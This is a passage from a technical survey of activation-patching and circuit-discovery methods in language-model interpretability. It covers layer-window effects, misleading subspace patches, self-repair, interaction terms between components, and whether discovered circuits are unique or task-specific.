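Meng's group restored ten MLP layers together because restoring single layers had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Like Meng's group, they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. The peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

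They suggest two explanations. Restoring only layer 15 leaves the residual stream partly corrupted, so the MLP in layer 16 adds its own corrupted output. Restoring layers 15 to 19 together also removes the corrupted outputs of layers 16 to 19. The layers may also carry out a step together that none of them can complete alone.

The probability scale can produce a gap of this size even if the layers act independently. Suppose each of five layers adds 0.4 to d and the correct answer starts at 10%. Each layer alone raises the probability by 4.2 points, which sums to 21 points over the five layers. Together they add 2 to d and raise the probability by 35 points, 1.7 times the sum. The probability scale can't be the only cause, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across their measures, which included the logit difference.

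A high peak from patching a window of layers may reflect real cooperation between them, but it measures the effect of the whole window. A peak for a ten-layer window centered on layer 17 doesn't show that layer 17 is decisive. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Choosing the unit

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues compare the kinds of mediator by what they can reveal and what they cost:

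| Unit | What it can reveal | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer, or its MLP or attention output | Which region of the network carries the information | Cheap to search, but doesn't show how the layer encodes or uses the information |
| Attention head | How information moves between token positions | Easy to list, but a head often has several roles, and others may compensate when it is ablated |
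| Neuron | The effect of a single coordinate | Numerous, and one neuron often responds to unrelated things; n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets |
| Subspace | A variable spread across many neurons | Needs a hypothesis, labeled examples and an optimization that can overfit |
| Sparse feature | Concepts that the researcher did not specify in advance | Needs a trained autoencoder, which reconstructs activations imperfectly, and someone to label the features |

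The best unit to patch depends on the goal. Heads or layers may be enough to locate a behavior. Subspaces suit a researcher who already has a hypothesis about a variable, and sparse features suit one who wants an explanation but has no hypothesis. The evidence that sparse features work better than neurons is mixed. The survey cites an experiment by Marks's group in which ablating features was much more effective than ablating neurons, but in the later MIB benchmark, features were no better than neurons at locating variables.

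A single direction can also be too simple, because each of the circles on which models represent numbers and months needs two dimensions.

### Subspaces and dormant pathways

Subspace patching changes only part of an activation. Let v be a direction of length 1, a the activation on the current prompt and b the activation on the other prompt. The patch gives a the same extent along v as b:

a patched = a + (b·v − a·v)v

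Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction v along which patching the activation changes the answer as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that the model may not normally use that direction.

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network. For an input x, its three hidden values are x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

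Patching an input of 1 from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would have given the same output, but this patch left the third value unchanged. Because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, patching along this direction also changed the dormant value, which changed the output.

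Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They patched between prompts with the two names in opposite order and measured the percentage by which the logit difference fell. Patching all the neurons of the layer-8 MLP gave −8%, meaning the difference rose slightly. Patching one learned direction among those neurons gave 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions of this neuron space have no influence on the MLP's output, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the figure dropped to 13.5%. Patching a direction learned in the residual stream gave 140.7%, and further experiments indicated that the model does use this direction.

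Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME could therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored it. This would help explain why causal tracing doesn't predict where editing works, as Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects directions that the model does use. In the tiny network, removing the ineffective part of the third value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length raises the output to 5. The misleading direction then passes the test too, because the network has only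 one output, so the example can't show whether the test works in a real MLP.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction in the layer-8 MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. That example is extreme, because the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% is therefore roughly 1.6, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would reverse the answer. The objection to the factual recall experiments is stronger, because each direction came from a single pair of facts and may only produce the other fact's answer.

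Neither group thinks this MLP contributes much to the task. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction misleading, whereas Wu and colleagues consider it a discovery about the network's geometry. The −8% for the whole MLP is a useful warning for researchers who want to know what the model normally does, because a direction inside a component should not matter more than the entire component unless something else in the activation normally cancels it.

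### Activations that no prompt produces

The patch in the tiny network creates a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often do this. Using two real prompts doesn't prevent it, because a mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.

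Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders, produce unnatural activations. The difference from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and the researcher mistakes it for the model's own mechanism. Adding a term to the training objective kept the activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy, but the term also penalizes harmless differences.

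Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. They added artificial pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can switch on when an intervention pushes a later layer outside its usual range. Running each intervention with and without the pathways shows whether its success depends on them.

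On gender prompts, the distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural one was worse than guessing at identifying which successful patches depended on an artificial pathway, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. Patched activations that depended on such a pathway tended to be closer to natural ones than those from other successful patches.

Liu and Chen propose a different test, in which they restrict later neurons to the range of values they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and check how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, and a refined version of the test recovered only part of the difference.

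When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on gender prompts in models with artificial pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary models contain such pathways.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement did so in one experiment, which searched at the last token and excluded the direction already found to carry the subject's grammatical number. Both figures could be too low because the test often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

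## Redundant and interacting components

A patch changes one component while the rest of the model keeps running on its original prompt, so the measured effect depends on what the other components are doing. Corrupting one of two heads may have no effect if either can supply the answer, and restoring one may have no effect if the answer needs both. In each case, patching in only one direction can give a score of zero to a head that matters.

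### The interaction term

Let Y₁₀ be the output when the prompt is x₁ but the mediator has the value it takes under x₀, and define Y₀₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁ in the same way. For a single prompt pair, the TE is then Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, the NDE is Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ and the NIE is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. Subtracting the NDE and the NIE from the TE leaves the interaction term:

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

If x₁ is the clean prompt and x₀ the corrupted one, the first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. The interaction term is the difference between these effects, so it is zero when the mediator has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the model runs on.

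Two logic gates show how large the gap can be. Suppose the mediator copies the input, so m = x, and x changes from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | y = x AND m | y = x OR m |
|---|---|---|
| Y₀₀, Y₁₀, Y₀₁, Y₁₁ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| TE | 1 | 1 |
| NDE | 0 | 1 |
| NIE (denoising m) | 0 | 1 |
| Noising m | 1 | 0 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

In the AND gate, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, so the total effect is entirely interaction. In the OR gate, the direct and indirect effects are each 1 because either input alone produces the output. They add up to 2, and the interaction term of −1 corrects the double counting. AND can be written as xm and OR as x + m − xm, and the interaction term is the coefficient of xm.

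The term also depends on the scale of measurement, as does the apparent synergy among gender-bias neurons.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Noising detects m in the AND gate but misses it in the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to an OR gate. They associate AND gates with components that work in series, such as a head that depends on an earlier head.

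If noising a component breaks a behavior, the component is necessary in the limited sense that the model fails without its clean value, even though everything else started from the clean prompt. If the behavior survives, the model may still be using the component. For example, neither input of the OR gate is necessary by itself, but corrupting both destroys the output.

When denoising a component restores a behavior, the component is sufficient only relative to that corrupted prompt, because the rest of the model still contributes whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common. A state that is sufficient when "Louvre" replaces "Colosseum" might not be sufficient when random words replace the whole sentence.

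The two tests also require different sets of connections for a whole circuit. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring two connections is enough, the one from "Nobel" to the attention head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve the behavior while corrupting everything else, a researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a successful denoising set as a cross-section of the circuit.

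Patching in both directions can still miss components. Suppose a model answers correctly if at least two of three heads have their clean values. Corrupting one head leaves two clean, which is enough, and restoring one head gives only one, which is not. Each head then has zero effect in both directions and a zero interaction term, although the three heads together determine the answer. Their effects appear only when two heads are patched at once.

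### Self-repair in a model trained without dropout

The backup heads for indirect object identification were an early sign of redundancy in a real model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar redundancy in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and CounterFact prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

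At the last token, they measured each attention and MLP layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt. They expected this ablation to lower the logit by at least as much as the direct contribution, because it should also disrupt later layers that use the output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than that.

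To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later layers restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3.

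McGrath and colleagues note that this model was trained without dropout. Wang's group had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads, but self-repair can evidently develop without it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of general text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair.

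"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured each attention head on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated when the head was removed. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

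Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, although that model has no later attention head or MLP that could compensate for them. The explanation is the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

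Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Self-repair can also occur because removing a component stops later neurons from suppressing its effect. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda often found a few neurons in the last MLP that accounted for much of the repair, but these neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors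 to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Neither normalization nor suppression involves a backup. With suppression, 0.3x is a fair estimate of what the model gains from the component, because the later subtraction is part of the component's normal effect. With a backup, 0.3x understates what the component does in the intact model. The size of the loss alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Rushing and Nanda caution that some self-repair may be a side effect of the ablation, and suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalization factor fixed.

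Most circuit findings probably hold even when other components compensate for the one being tested. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when this repair considerably shrinks their measured effects. Findings are less reliable for borderline components and for tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as indirect object identification.

### How large the interactions are

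In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove when the interaction term can be large. Let δ_M be the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything that bypasses it through the residual stream or the other heads in its layer. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output measure over the region between the four runs. It describes how strongly the later layers curve. The interaction disappears if the component doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers respond linearly.

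For example, suppose the later layers square the sum of the component's output and the bypass. The component's output rises from 0 to 1, and the bypass rises from 0 to 2. The interaction is 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4, which equals the product of the two changes, 1 and 2, and the second derivative of the square, which is 2.

Interactions should therefore be small when the two prompts are nearly the same. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising effect and again by denoising effect. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed.

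| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The Greater-Than task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt changes 1732 to 1701. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

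A rank correlation gives heads with almost no effect as much weight as important ones, so a low correlation could reflect noise among unimportant heads. But for indirect object identification with unrelated names, the important heads also changed rank. The table shows effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
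| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring a name mover head has a large denoising effect because the head writes "Mary" into a run that wouldn't otherwise favor that name. When the head is removed from the clean run, other heads largely compensate. Restoring S-inhibition, induction or previous token heads can't recover "Mary", because these heads only help direct attention and the name doesn't appear in the corrupted prompt.

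Removing the interaction term would not give a better ranking. The top 26 heads by denoising include only one of the circuit's nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. The top 26 by noising include all nine but omit name mover 9.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic, since it shows which scores depend on the state of the rest of the model.

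They also found that every interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on such transformers, but a method can succeed on those 99 without being able to handle interactions.

### Effects of whole sets

Circuit studies usually ablate many components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set is the sum of the individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For a pair,

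cross-interaction(A, B) = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

The cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the two inputs of the OR gate and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for those of the AND gate. A positive value means each component matters more when the other is removed. The signs are the reverse of those for INT, which compares a component's effect under the clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit has almost as many cross-interactions as subsets of heads, and lists of single-head scores don't include them.

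Interactions between components can be large enough that noising more heads lowers performance less. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit for indirect object identification lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favor the correct name when the circuit is intact, and noising them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is noised, they favor the wrong name, so noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

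### Searching over sets

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) develops a search that accounts for these interactions, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then without Suzy's throw the bottle would not have broken. A fact held fixed this way is called a witness.

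In a transformer, the witnesses are later components that the researcher keeps at their clean values while noising an earlier one, so that the later components can't compensate. Without witnesses, noising the backup name movers as a group had a larger effect than noising the name movers, 0.74 compared with 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. Path patching also freezes other heads. But freezing every later head would hide the effect of heads that act through later ones, such as the induction heads, so the new method can average over random choices of witnesses.

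The search algorithm, JuntaLearner, works as follows:

1. Give every head the same inclusion score.
2. Draw several sets of k heads, favoring heads with higher scores, and optionally choose witnesses among the later heads.
3. Noise each set and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the drawn sets more effective.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. In GPT-2 small, k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
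6. Rank the heads by their accumulated gradients, limiting the influence of any single step.

A set that contains two redundant heads has a large effect even if neither head does alone, so the search can find them.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", which is the effect of noising only the circuit as a share of the effect of noising all heads. A third measure, "net", is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better.

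| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient-based estimates but was only about 0.01 ahead of exact noising. Exact noising therefore achieves most of the same improvement over EAP and EAP-IG without modeling interactions. The tuned version of JuntaLearner did better, but its scores are the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and model, chosen separately for each measure. The standard methods had no comparable tuning.

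Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them gave better predicted scores than training on single heads, for all three measures in all three models. Using all eligible witnesses lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the net score in Qwen. None of the three fixed settings in the table uses witnesses.

*Slaying the Hydra* also compares JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, on the MIB benchmark. JuntaLearner had better kill and net scores, and its circuits matched the full model's performance more closely, but Matryoshka Attribution recovered more of that performance with very small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution's objective noises everything outside the circuit, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient, while JuntaLearner's noises the circuit itself, which tests whether the model can do without it. In a model with backups, these objectives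 can favor different components.

### Costs and changes to earlier findings

Measuring the interaction term for every component takes twice as many patched runs as noising alone. Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads adds 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing all subsets is impossible. JuntaLearner's training budget doesn't depend on the number of heads, so it saves time only in large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. In the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

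The corrections don't change several earlier findings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically. The name movers also keep their role, because Wang's group had identified them with path patching, which stopped other heads from compensating. Ordinary noising would have made one of these name movers, head 9.6, look harmful.

The label "backup" is less well supported, because a head that resembles a name mover does not necessarily substitute for one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Others do respond to the ablation. The effect of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 changes from hurting the task to helping it. These results do not strictly contradict those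 of Wang's group, which measured direct effects after mean ablation.

A 2023 study of Greater-Than described the early MLPs of GPT-2 small mainly as a chain, in which later MLPs depend on earlier ones. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects (0.891). The two MLPs therefore partly compensate for each other, which the chain doesn't explain.

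Neither 2026 paper repeats the causal tracing of facts. Tracing is a form of denoising, so its scores don't include the interaction term, but it can miss components that help only when others are also restored.

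## Whether a discovered circuit is unique, stable and specific to its task

Restoring head 9.9 in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference for indirect object identification by 2.58. Repeating the experiment with the same model, prompts, patch and measure will give the same number. The claim that this head belongs to "the circuit" for the task is stronger, because another set of components might reproduce the behavior just as well.

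*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the statistical concept of identifiability to separate claims about a component's indirect effect from claims that the component is the site of the mechanism. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence is compatible with only one value of it. The indirect effect is identifiable because the researcher fully specifies the model and the intervention. The site of the mechanism is not identifiable if the model has several routes that would each be enough to produce the behavior.

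### Several correct circuits for one network

The paper's example is an OR gate whose two inputs, units A and B, both copy a value X that is 0 or 1, so the output always equals X. If researchers set everything outside a proposed circuit to zero, a circuit containing only A reproduces the output, as does one containing only B or one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the one with both units. Since A and B are interchangeable, no general preference for simplicity gives a reason to favor one over the other.

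More interventions would help, but more prompts wouldn't, because X has only two values. The table shows the network's output, and the output each circuit predicts, when researchers force one unit to a fixed value.

| Intervention | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
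| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both units is right every time. Here the researchers know which interventions will distinguish the candidates, but finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

Networks that researchers did not design by hand have the same ambiguity. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues that trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every explanation that passed the usual tests. Many circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers required both faithfulness and minimal size.

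### Different connections that do the same work

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but researchers can run a search repeatedly and compare the results. Makou and colleagues, whose agreement experiment was described earlier, did this mainly with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth word. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency group, and a fifth mixed the groups in proportion to natural frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition on newly sampled words, which gave 75 circuits in total.

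These circuits are good by the usual standards, since each performed better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any of them reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44%. But in Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs for the same condition. The overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) averaged 0.385 when they came from the same condition and 0.366 when they came from different conditions.

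Circuits with different connections performed the same task. A circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies ranging from 0.990 to 1.017. A test for specialization by word frequency started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition where ACDC had found them and by 73 points on the others. If connections handled only rare words, adding them would have raised accuracy mainly on rare words.

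Suppose one step of a computation works if any two of five connections remain intact. ACDC then keeps only two of the five, and small differences between the prompts can decide which two. All ten possible pairs support the step, and many of them do not overlap.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the condition where ACDC had found the connections. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which replaced the values of removed connections with those from a prompt without the repetition. They note that the advantage vanished when they used zeros as the replacement values and was not statistically significant when they used averages. Neither result is convincing evidence for this explanation. With zeros, the three largest models could hardly copy at all, so there was little performance left to compare. With averages, the advantage in these models was larger,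 at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but too variable to be significant. The connections may therefore be weakly specialized, although their general benefit is much larger.

The researchers also swapped the hidden state at the last token between prompts with words of different frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the prediction followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer with the strongest effect, which was in the upper part of each network. Swapping the state there can carry over the finished answer, so the result doesn't show that the model computed both answers in the same way.

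### What different mechanisms would look like

These tests are informative only if they can also detect two mechanisms when a model has them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating MLPs impaired only recall from the table.

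For those six models, circuits from repeated runs on the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. More importantly, connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. They scored −0.06 on a scale where 1 means connections help equally in both conditions and 0 means they help only in their own. In the frequency experiment, the scores were between 0.81 and 0.97.

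Failure to transfer is therefore better evidence than low overlap that mechanisms differ, especially when a separate ablation supports it. High overlap can also wrongly suggest a shared mechanism. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head carried different internal signals for different prompt templates.

The control is limited because its two mechanisms were unusually easy to separate, and competing mechanisms in a pretrained model may be less distinct. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions together. If a model used the same connection at one position for rare words and at another for common words, these tests could miss the difference.

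### How the rest of the model is removed

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the method of ablation, and the copying circuits are an extreme case. In the three largest models, the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate when the removed connections carried values from the corrupted prompt. Accuracy fell to near chance when those connections carried zeros instead. When they carried averages, it ranged from 14% to 68% across all five models.

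The low scores don't necessarily mean that the circuits are wrong. ACDC selected them to preserve what differs between a prompt with a repetition and one without. Zero ablation also removes what the two prompts have in common, which the circuits weren't selected to preserve. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation method, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same method.

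Researchers also choose which connections to leave intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five conditions, Pythia-1.4b was about 12% accurate. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 85 points. So a study can identify components that are enough for the task but omit most of the connections they need.

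### Circuits that matter for every task

A circuit that recurs on every prompt may still be uninformative about the task if the same components matter for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a simple multiple-choice task about colors, and easy and hard science questions.

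For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the components with EAP-IG or with RelP, a related method that replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output among the components layer by layer. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

They measured consistency as the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed that task's circuit with how much it fell, on average, when they removed each of the other five. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing the others lowered it by 55 on average, the specificity gap would be 5 points.

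| Unit and method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. On most tasks, removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, but they also mattered for other tasks. The search method affected the result more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

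Part of the low specificity comes from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of its components has 23. More than 90% of the components in the Gemma models' EAP-IG circuits were MLPs, so a circuit of this size includes nearly every MLP in the model. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 MLPs must share at least 18, whatever the tasks.

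Setting whole MLPs to zero is also an imprecise test, because it removes their general functions along with any that are specific to the task. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead, but those also erase information about the current prompt. The experiment shows that several tasks need the same components, but not that the model uses the same algorithm for each task. Patching in activations from a closely matched prompt would test more narrowly whether those components carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

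The low consistency of neuron circuits is less of a problem than it seems because the circuits are large. These models have at least 229,000 MLP neurons, so each prompt's circuit contains at least 23,000. Even if only 3.9% of those recur across prompts, that is about 900 neurons. Removing the recurring neurons usually reduced performance on their own task far more than on other tasks. Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

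Some task-specific components also appeared at the coarser level. Ablating the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

### Random baselines and new prompts

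Comparing a circuit with random circuits tests whether removing the same number of randomly chosen components would do as much damage, but it can't establish that the circuit is unique. Almost every random selection from thousands of connections fails, so a circuit can outperform all the random circuits it is compared with even if millions of other circuits work too.

Repeating the search is more informative. Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times, or five for models with at least a billion parameters, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In their experiment, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 points. But the combined circuit can omit a real route that the search finds only occasionally.

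Another baseline asks whether a method would find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent test for a neural network applies the same method to B copies with random weights and computes

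p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the original model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper tried the test on probes, not circuits. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random copies of the model at any layer.

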